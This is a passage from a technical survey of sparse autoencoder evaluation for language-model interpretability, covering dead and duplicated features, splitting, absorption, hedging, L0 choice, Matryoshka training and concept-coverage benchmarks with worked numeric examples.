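This rule resembles the resampling of SAE features, which also redirects dead elements toward badly reconstructed activations. The researchers tested the rule on news articles in RoBERTa by removing the assigned concept's direction and checking whether the model's prediction changed. Predictions changed in 87.9% of cases with the rule and 83.4% without it. The average change in confidence rose only from 0.714 to 0.729 with the rule. This is modest evidence from one model and one dataset. The test measured how much the concepts matter to the model's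 predictions, but not how many codes the rule saved.

Wang and colleagues added moving averages and resets to their recommender at the same time, which raised the number of active codes in the first codebook from 512 to all 4,096. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Better starting positions

Another approach spreads the codes across the data before training begins. Yu and colleagues start with the encoder output farthest from the average, then repeatedly add the output farthest from its nearest existing code. This did better than random starting positions in three of four tests. On movie reviews in RoBERTa, removing a concept changed 45.6% of predictions, compared with 29.3% for the random start. On news articles in Qwen, the random start changed more, 22.6% compared with 19.6%. The random codes came from a uniform distribution rather than the data, which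 makes them a weak comparison. Choosing the farthest outputs also favors outliers, so some codes may begin with very few tokens.

The evidence for k-means initialization, which starts the codes at the centers of clusters in the data, is mixed too. Garg and colleagues found that it usually did better on their removal test than starting from randomly chosen activations, but Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit.

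Well-placed initial codes can also stop matching the data if the encoder moves its outputs away from them. Garg and colleagues' encoder blends the original activation with a transformed version, which has weight α. With α fixed at 0, the outputs stayed where the codes had been placed, and perplexity began at 238. With α fixed at 1, the untrained encoder moved the outputs away, and perplexity began at 1.2 and reached only 15 after 30 passes through the data. The researchers therefore let α change during training but capped it at 0.5, which gave a final perplexity of 211.

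The cap made the codebook's usage more even without improving reconstruction. Reconstruction loss was 0.032 for the encoder with α at 1, 0.033 for the capped version, and 0.045 with α at 0. This may be partly because the decoder can also use the original lower-layer activations, so it can reconstruct well even when the codes carry little information.

Garg and colleagues also tried to spread usage by choosing at random among the five nearest codes during training, with closer codes more likely. This barely helped, giving a perplexity of 211, compared with 207 when they always used the nearest code.

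### Matching the distributions

Fang and colleagues' own remedy adds a loss that makes the codes as a group resemble the data as a group. It treats both as bell-shaped clouds and measures the *Wasserstein distance* between them. In one dimension, this is

distance = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the data, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the codes. If the data have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is √26, or about 5.1. The version for many dimensions also compares how the dimensions vary together.

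The mean and spread of the codes depend on every code, so a loss on them gives even a code that has never won an activation a gradient that moves it toward the data. This breaks the feedback loop that keeps unused codes unused. The loss adjusts only the codes, so it doesn't distort the encoder's outputs.

In the image models, distribution matching kept every code in use even with 100,000 codes, and perplexity reached about 93,000. With 16,384 codes, it raised perplexity to 43 times the level under standard training but lowered reconstruction loss by only 18%.

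The bell-curve assumption could cause problems in language models, where massive activations put a few tokens extremely far from the rest. In a simulation with two separated clusters of data, the method's performance declined as the clusters moved apart. An alternative that compares all pairs of points and codes declined less but took much more computing time. Fang and colleagues tested both methods only on images and simulated data. Distribution matching also makes usage nearly even, which is a doubtful goal for a dictionary of concepts, as the previous section explains.

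## Live features that add no coverage: duplicates, splitting and absorption

A dictionary with no dead features can still miss many concepts, because several live features may share one concept, or a feature may leave out part of the concept it seems to represent. Suppose the concept is "musical instrument", and 40% of the instruments in a sample of text are pianos, 30% are guitars and 30% are violins. As in the earlier example with countries, a feature matches the concept if it fires on at least 80% of the instruments and at least 80% of its firings are on instruments.

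| Case | Live features | Match for "musical instrument"? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Two that fire on every instrument and point in nearly the same direction | Yes, twice |
| Splitting | One each for pianos, guitars and violins | No, the broadest fires on 40% of instruments |
| Absorption | One for every instrument except violins, and one for violins | No, the general one fires on 70% |
| Hedging | One that fires on every instrument but points partly toward "violin", which has no feature of its own | Yes, but its direction is wrong |

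Utilization is 100% in all four cases.

### Duplicates

To find duplicates, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions and count the features whose similarity to their nearest neighbor is above some cutoff, such as 0.95. The original sparsity penalty does not prevent duplicates. If reconstructing an activation requires a strength of 5 along some direction, the penalty is 5λ whether one feature fires at strength 5 or two identical features fire at strengths 3 and 2. In a TopK SAE, the second feature would take up a slot that a more useful feature could fill.

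Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, count dead and duplicated features separately and then combine them. For a dictionary of M features:

usable fraction = 1 − (dead + duplicated) / M

They propose a training method that drops the SAE's encoder and instead searches for the best strengths for each activation. It then refits those strengths without the sparsity penalty, and it penalizes features that fire together and point in similar directions. To see what each part contributes, they trained stripped-down versions with 12,288 features on the image model CLIP and the small language model Pythia-160M:

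| Model and version | Dead | Duplicated | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, search only | 0 | 9,270 | 25% |
| CLIP, search and refitting | 0 | 5,564 | 55% |
| CLIP, full method | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Pythia, search only | 9,767 | 2,144 | 3% |
| Pythia, search and refitting | 0 | 3,191 | 74% |
| Pythia, full method | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first CLIP dictionary has no dead features, but three quarters of its features are duplicates, so the dead count alone would make it look much better than it is. Ordinary SAEs did much better than these stripped-down versions, with about 95% of their features usable on average. ReLU SAEs were especially prone to duplicates, while TopK SAEs and their relatives had many dead features in some settings.

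Duplicates can also make a dictionary look more reproducible. On CLIP, the version with 5,564 duplicates had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 between matched features from different training runs, compared with 0.78 for the full method. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates from that version, its score fell.

The usable fraction depends on how researchers count duplicates. If 1,000 live features include 100 pairs with identical decoder directions, discarding both members of each pair leaves 800 features, while keeping one from each pair leaves 900, the number of distinct directions. Two features with the same decoder direction may also fire on different text, so comparing their activations helps determine whether one is redundant.

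### Splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. To detect this, researchers train dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations and check whether one feature in the smaller dictionary has several counterparts in the larger one. Dictionary stitching, a more elaborate comparison, moves features from one dictionary into another. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represent new concepts. At that rate, if a dictionary grew from 10,000 to 20,000 features, about 6,700 of the 20,000 would represent new concepts. The other 13,300 would represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, using fewer features per token.

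Researchers can also find splits within a single dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that identify a word's first letter in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for Gemma 2. In one dictionary, two features shared the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. The second feature for L raised F1 by about 0.08, while no extra feature for N raised it by as much as 0.01.

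Splitting the L feature does little harm, because anyone who wants all the L words can combine two easily identified features. Splitting is useful when the narrow features also capture distinctions that the broad one missed. In one of Choi and colleagues' smaller CLIP dictionaries, a single feature represented golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six corresponding features, which responded to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. A Pythia feature for plants similarly split into features for plant species, cultivation and flowers.

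The six retriever features do not appear to be duplicates. Each had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the original feature and about 0.5 with each of the others. If each direction is 0.7 times the original plus a perpendicular part unrelated to those of the other features, any two will have a cosine similarity of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The shared retriever direction therefore accounts for nearly all of their similarity. The features also fired on partly different images, with any two overlapping on 32–50% of the images that activated at least one of them.

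Splitting reduces coverage when the feature for a broad concept disappears and the narrower features that replace it are hard to collect. If 200 instruments each have their own feature, a researcher who wants to monitor the model for any mention of an instrument has to find all 200.

Composition wastes features in a similar way. Ten colors and ten shapes need only 20 features, two of which fire on a red triangle. If an SAE learns "red triangle" as a single feature, only one feature fires, but the SAE then needs 100 features to cover all the combinations, and none of them represents "red" alone. Because features like "red triangle" and "red square" share a component, Bussmann and colleagues look for composition by averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature.

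### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature still exists and appears to work. It happens when one concept implies another, as "violin" implies "instrument". Suppose the language model represents "instrument" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "violin", so a piano's activation is (1, 0) and a violin's is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) uses both features on a violin, with a total strength of 2. If the violin feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the violin's activation by itself at a strength of 1.41, and the instrument feature can stay inactive. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but absorption lowers the number of active features from two to one and the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ.

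The instrument feature does not fire on a violin because its encoder row changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which gives 1 for a piano and 0 for a violin. Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so inspecting it would not reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setting. They also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with four true features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption affected only that pair.

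Absorption can be partial when feature strengths vary. When the strength of the general true feature varied slightly, its matching SAE feature still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the general true feature dropped to 0.75, the SAE feature stopped firing. A coverage test that checks only whether a feature fires would miss the reduction to 0.22.

A dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B contains a real case of absorption. One feature identifies words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting this feature to zero sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers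 removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter from that component.

Chanin and colleagues' *first-letter test* looks for such cases systematically:

1. Give the model examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and record the activation at the new word.
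2. For each letter, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations.
3. Find the main SAE feature for that letter, plus any others that the F1 rule identifies as part of a split.
4. On words kept out of training, find those that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these main features are silent.
5. For each such word, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the average score of the other letters.
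6. Count an absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 greater than the next largest.

absorption rate = absorptions / words the probe classifies correctly

If the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main features miss 150 of them, and 90 of those pass the last step, then the absorption rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. Step 3 keeps the test from counting a harmless split, such as separate features for uppercase and lowercase L, as absorption.

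Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues measured a very high rate of 0.49 in a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, and the average letter was split across three features.

The original test is conservative, because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several features share the work. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter to a later token and zeroing a feature at the word has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced steps 5 and 6 in SAEBench with a comparison of contributions to the probe's direction. If the main features contribute M and the absorbing features contribute A, the score for that word is

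absorption score = A / (A + M)

A word scores 0.75 if absorbing features contribute 3 and the main feature contributes 1. This version works at every layer, but its published settings count any other feature with a positive contribution as absorbing, so accidental overlap could raise the score. Both versions test only spelling, so they don't measure how often other features, such as one for deception, have gaps.

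*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "absorption" for a nearly opposite outcome, in which a dictionary keeps the general direction and loses the specific ones. The paper derives when this outcome gives a lower loss. If k specific concepts are present at once, each with a distinctive part of length α, separate features add λk to the loss. A single shared feature adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it gives the lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two concepts and 1.33 for four. One concept has no finite threshold, so the formula doesn't predict this outcome for a token that mentions only a violin.

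### A low absorption score with a bad cause

SAEBench's results for ReLU SAEs, described earlier, show why absorption scores should be reported with the number of dead features. The original ReLU SAEs scored well on absorption, while their better-trained replacements scored worst. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the many dead features in the originals.

This explanation fits the way absorption works. A dead violin feature can't fire in place of the instrument feature, so the instrument feature has to fire on violins itself. A dictionary of 65,536 features with 80% dead has only about 13,000 live ones, and smaller dictionaries tend to have less absorption. This may improve coverage of the instrument concept, but it leaves "violin" with none. Ranking these SAEs by absorption alone would have favored the ones with the most dead features.

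### Hedging

Absorption requires the dictionary to have a separate feature for each concept. If it has room for only one, the feature it keeps may blend the two. In the instrument example, suppose 30% of activations are pianos, (1, 0), 10% are violins, (1, 1), and the rest are zero. A single feature along (1, 0) reconstructs pianos perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on each violin, for an average error of 0.1. The best single direction is about (0.96, 0.29). It does slightly worse on pianos but much better on violins, which lowers the average error to 0.07. Training therefore favors a feature that points partly toward "violin", even on tokens about pianos.

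Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect in *Feature Hedging* and studied it by training one-feature SAEs on two true features. When the rarer feature implied the main one, the SAE feature mixed in the rarer one at about a quarter of the main one's weight. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the blended feature fires no more often than a pure one. When the two tended to occur apart, the SAE feature for one included a negative amount of the other. The SAE feature pointed in the correct direction when the two were independent. It also did so when they were weakly positively correlated without either implying the other, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

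In a real dictionary, nobody knows the correct directions, so the researchers look at what happens when the dictionary gets more room:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 extra features.
2. Train both versions on the same additional text.
3. Measure how far the original features' decoder directions differ between the two versions along the directions of the new features.
4. Subtract the same measurement for 64 random directions, and average over the original features.

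If adding a violin feature along (0, 1) moves the instrument feature's decoder direction from (0.96, 0.29) to (1, 0), the change along the violin direction is 0.29. This change is called the *hedging degree*. It is measured with decoder directions because absorption changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell as dictionary width increased from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero. It was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones. In one case, the researchers added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new feature learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose component along the new feature's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

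Widening a dictionary therefore tends to increase absorption and reduce hedging, while narrowing it tends to do the opposite.

### The wrong L0

A dictionary with enough features can still blend them if too few are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 correlated true features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 features at three values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every true feature. At 18, it learned many of them correctly, but its other features were mixtures. At 5, every feature was a mixture.

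Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88. With only five features available per activation, a blended direction can account for parts of several true features. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, which at a low L0 would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

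To find a better L0, the researchers use the fact that most features should be irrelevant to any given activation. A clean direction for "violin" should have a dot product near zero with an activation about tax law, but a blended direction may pick up something unrelated. The check works as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from a batch of b activations.
2. Compute the dot product of every activation with every decoder direction.
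3. Sort all the results from largest to smallest and take the one at position n × b, with n well above the likely L0.
4. Repeat for SAEs trained with different L0 values, and choose the L0 that gives the lowest result.

In the synthetic data, the result was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both n = 12 and n = 18. The average cosine similarity between decoder directions also worked as a guide. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 this check selected matched the L0 that performed best at predicting concepts from a few features.

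Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. That would be a particular concern for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with an L0 of 10. But language models may not have a single correct L0 the way synthetic data does. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 varied by task, and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### Matryoshka training and its costs

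Matryoshka training reduces absorption by requiring nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own. Suppose the instrument feature is in the smallest portion and the violin feature is in a larger one. If the instrument feature fires on a violin, (1, 1), the smallest portion reconstructs it as (1, 0), with an error of 1. If the instrument feature doesn't fire, the smallest portion reconstructs it as (0, 0), with an error of 2. The violin feature can't reduce that error because it isn't in the smallest portion.

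Bussmann and colleagues saw absorption in SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on Lily or Sue, which had their own features. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had a specific feature for each name and a general feature that still fired on both.

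They also trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features in five nested portions, the smallest containing 2,048. These are their results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased with dictionary size for every type of SAE they tested, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Their advantage was clearest at 65,000 features and may be small or absent in smaller dictionaries. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the others. They also don't ensure that different training runs will find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

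Hedging is a less visible drawback. The smallest portion is in effect a narrow SAE, so it tends to blend "violin" into "instrument" for the same reason as the one-feature dictionary above. Absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds it, so the researchers who described hedging tried to cancel the two effects by giving the smaller portions less weight in the loss. In a toy example with one general true feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner portion gave almost perfect features.

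On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each of five portions a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. These weights did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka training on splitting and on two SAEBench concept tests, while absorption stayed low. Heavier weights on the small portions did better on a third concept test, and they could not fully explain why. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance absorption and hedging for every feature, and suggested learning a separate balance for each.

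## Testing coverage against a list of known concepts

The first-letter test examines how well a dictionary handles 26 known concepts. To measure coverage, researchers use a longer and more varied list:

1. Choose a list of concepts.
2. Collect text and label each token or passage with the concepts it contains.
3. Run the text through the language model and the dictionary, and record where each feature fires.
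4. Score every feature as a detector of every concept, and keep the best score for each concept.
5. Report the share of concepts whose best score reaches a threshold.

The usual score is F1. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that fall on the concept, recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a threshold τ, coverage is then

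coverage = (number of concepts c for which maxᵢ F1(i, c) ≥ τ) / (number of concepts on the list)

where i runs over all the features. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labeled tokens refer to volcanoes, and three features are candidates:

| Feature | Firings | Firings on volcanoes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 150 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |
| B | 100 | 95 | 95% | 47.5% | 0.63 |
| C | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 100% | 0.04 |

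Feature A is the best match, so the dictionary covers volcanoes at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that an F1 of α guarantees a precision and a recall of at least α/(2 − α). That minimum is 67% for an F1 of 0.8 but only 33% for an F1 of 0.5, so if the threshold is 0.5, a feature that passes may fire on inputs without the concept as often as two times out of three.

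F1 also depends on how common the concept is in the sample. Feature C, which fires on everything, would score 0.67 if half the tokens referred to volcanoes. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, instead scores features by MCC, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that gives no credit to a feature that always fires. F1 also counts faint and strong firings equally. *MAxBench* helps with this by trying nine cutoffs for how strongly a feature must fire and keeping the best.

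### Choices that change the score

The threshold matters most when many matches are mediocre. If the best scores for three concepts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0.5 and 33% at 0.7. Some papers avoid a threshold by averaging the best scores, which gives 0.6 here. But ten concepts that each score 0.6 have the same average as six perfect matches and four concepts with no match.

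The concept list determines how hard the test is. A list of programming languages will probably produce a higher score than a list of legal doctrines. Some concepts may not be in the language model at all, and counting those against the dictionary would be unfair. Researchers therefore often train a linear probe on the raw activations with the same labels. If the probe fails too, the activations may not contain the concept in a form that an SAE could find. The list can also favor one dictionary over another. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an apparent advantage of one SAE design may only reflect differences in what its training data covered.

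The *matching rule* determines whether a single feature must match a concept or a small group of features can match it together. Suppose 100 chess positions have a white knight on f3, and four features each fire on a different 25 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, for an F1 of 0.4. A rule that predicts the knight whenever any of the four fires has an F1 of 1. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies image models, tests both one-to-one and many-to-one matching.

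### Chance matches

With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 65,536 features on 20 passages, ten with the concept and ten without, and each feature fires at random on half of all passages. A given feature has a 0.002% chance of classifying at least 19 of the 20 correctly, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 65,536 will do so, with an F1 of about 0.95. On 20 new passages, that feature would classify about ten correctly.

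A larger sample reduces the problem. With 1,000 passages, the best of these random features would typically classify about 57% correctly. A more direct solution is to choose the best feature on one part of the labeled data and score it on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this for a physics model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into three parts for training the SAE, selecting features and judging them.

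The latter paper also requires a concept to occur at least 60 times before scoring it, because some scores can be as high for a coincidence as for a real match. One such score is a word's frequency among a feature's firings divided by its frequency in the whole sample. Suppose a feature fires 50 times in 100,000 tokens. A word that occurs 40 times, always where the feature fires, scores 0.8/0.0004, or 2,000. A word that occurs only once, at one of the firings, scores 0.02/0.00001, which is also 2,000.

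Testing on held-out data removes the effect of luck, but a feature can still score well because the concept strongly affects the activations. Many directions, including random ones, will then partly detect it. Researchers therefore need to compare the feature with the best of an equally large set of random features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a random direction among its controls, and the neutrino study compares each candidate with features that fire about as often.

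### Chess and Othello

Concepts in board games are easy to label because a program can compute the exact position after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models trained to predict moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that both track the board position internally.

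The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model, with 4,096 or 8,192 features. Their main list of concepts records which piece is on which square. It has 768 entries for chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 for Othello. They scored each dictionary in two ways:

- *Coverage* is the average over all concepts of the best single feature's F1. A feature counts as firing when it exceeds some fraction of its own maximum strength, and they try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9.
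- *Board reconstruction* allows many features per concept. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature that indicates a concept with a precision of at least 95%. On another 1,000 games, they predict that the concept is present whenever any of its features fires, and compute F1 for the whole board.

These are the best results:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
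|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on raw activations | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The linear probes show that the activations contain nearly all the information about the board. SAEs on the same chess model have mediocre coverage but score well on the other measure. The researchers attribute the gap to features that detect configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates each piece but misses most positions that contain only one of them. The dictionaries therefore contain much more information about the board than their coverage suggests, but in features that don't correspond to single squares.

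Both measures favored the larger dictionaries, while L0 and loss recovered showed no difference between the two sizes.

A second list covers strategic concepts in chess, and the scores vary widely:

| Concept | Linear probe | Best coverage score | Best coverage score, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
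| The player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.96 for the queen is very weak evidence, because an SAE on a model with random weights scores 0.93. Players usually still have their queens early in the game, so a feature that tracks the move number can score well. The scores for check and en passant are much stronger evidence. Probes also score poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent these concepts in a way that an SAE could capture.

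A small change to the list can have a similar effect. The researchers left out pieces that were still on their starting squares. Without those pieces, an SAE on the model's first layer, where activations contain very little information about the board, has a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including them raises the score to 0.52.

### A reference dictionary built from labels

In natural language, nobody can compute which concepts a model should be tracking, so Makelov and colleagues chose a narrow task for which earlier research had identified most of them. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

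Before testing any SAE, the researchers built a *supervised dictionary* from these labels. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the overall average. They reconstructed an activation by adding the three relevant vectors to the overall average.

Suppose the overall average activation is (2, 1), and the average is (5, 1) when the single name is Ann and (2, 3) when the repeated name is Tom. Subtracting the overall average gives the vectors (3, 0) for Ann and (0, 2) for Tom. If we ignore word order, adding both vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction of (5, 3) for this prompt. If the vector for Eve as the single name is (−1, 2), replacing Ann's vector with Eve's changes the activation to (1, 5), and the model should behave as if the prompt had named Eve instead of Ann. More than 80% of the time, the model gave the same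 answer after such an edit as it did when the researchers inserted activations from a prompt that really differed in this way.

This check shows that the three attributes are in the activations and that the model uses them. So if an SAE lacks features for them, the problem is more likely to be in the SAE than in the list.

The researchers then tested SAEs trained on the task's own prompts and SAEs trained on web text. They let a feature match either one name or a group, with up to ten names for the first kind of SAE and 30 for the second. Both kinds had many features with a high F1 for the attributes or for such groups, but they were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary, which changes an attribute by swapping one feature for another. With the web-text SAEs, the researchers often had to change 32 or more features to get a noticeable effect, which made these SAEs about as good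 for editing as task SAEs with directions fixed at random. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without giving much control over it. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better-tuned ones might have done better.

In one attention head, the activations contained both the single name and the repeated name, and the model relied on both. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned features for many of the single names but few of the repeated names, at an F1 threshold of 0.5. The supervised dictionary helped explain this gap, because its vectors for the single names were slightly longer. When the researchers shrank the single-name part of the activations, the SAEs learned more of the repeated names. They use the term *feature occlusion* for this effect, in which SAEs can miss a concept that matters to the model because another concept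 in the same activations is slightly stronger.

### Sparse probing

Building a supervised dictionary takes a detailed understanding of the task. Large benchmarks instead use *sparse probing*, which needs only labeled text:

1. Collect texts with and without a concept.
2. Find the k features whose average strength differs most between the two groups.
3. Train a simple classifier on those k features.
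4. Measure its accuracy on held-out texts.

With k = 1, the classifier uses a single feature and learns a cutoff for it. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Their 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets and cover professions, product reviews, news topics, human languages and programming languages. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. All the SAEs clearly beat a baseline that used the k most informative entries of the raw activation and scored 0.65 on Gemma 2 2B. However, the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, so the test barely distinguished between designs.

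An accuracy score of this kind can't be compared with F1 on ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of texts with a concept and 10% of texts without it. On a test set where half the texts contain the concept, its accuracy is 90%. If only 1% of texts contain the concept, just 8% of the feature's firings are correct, and its F1 is 0.15. A concept can therefore score as well detected in sparse probing even if, on ordinary text, the feature fires mostly on texts without it.

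Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled a much larger suite of 113 datasets. Some tasks are simple, such as whether a sentence contains "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. SAEBench later added a version of this suite. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran both tests on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features:

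| Test | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with five features |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original 35 tasks | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| The 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 |

Four extra features add 13 points on the original tasks but less than 4 on the larger suite. The original tasks suggest that concepts are spread over several features, while the larger suite suggests that the first feature provides most of the information the classifier needs. The two tests also train their classifiers differently, so the choice of concepts may not fully explain the difference. Chanin found the larger suite the most reliable of the benchmark's measures, though it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

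Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether SAE features make better classifiers than raw activations. In Gemma 2 9B, they compared SAE probes, which usually used 16 or 128 features, to five standard methods applied to the raw activations. To keep luck from favoring SAEs, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured it on test data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes when the labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts.

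In coverage tests, the raw-activation probe is mainly useful as an upper bound on how well the features can detect a concept. If the probe detects a concept well and the best few features don't, the dictionary has either lost the concept or spread it across many features. A small difference between the probe and the features doesn't mean the concept is missing.

The same study includes several matches that would mislead anyone who looked only at the scores:

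- One feature detected "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but didn't fire on the French translation at all. It matched an English phrase, not the concept of a living room.
- Another had an AUC of 0.82 at telling AI-written text from human text, but it fired mostly on punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end with a period.
- A third seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels. Many of the labels were wrong: a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them.

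The first two cases make coverage look better than it is, and the third makes it look worse. Testing the chosen feature on text from a different source would reveal the first two problems. Finding the third requires reading the disagreements.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

A dictionary can also represent a concept through features that are each about something broader. Suppose it has no feature for New York City, but one feature fires on large cities that aren't capitals and another on places in New York State. In a sample with 100 mentions of the city, the counts might be:

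| Rule | Firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large non-capital city | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| In New York State | 400 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Both | 110 | 91% | 100% | 0.95 |

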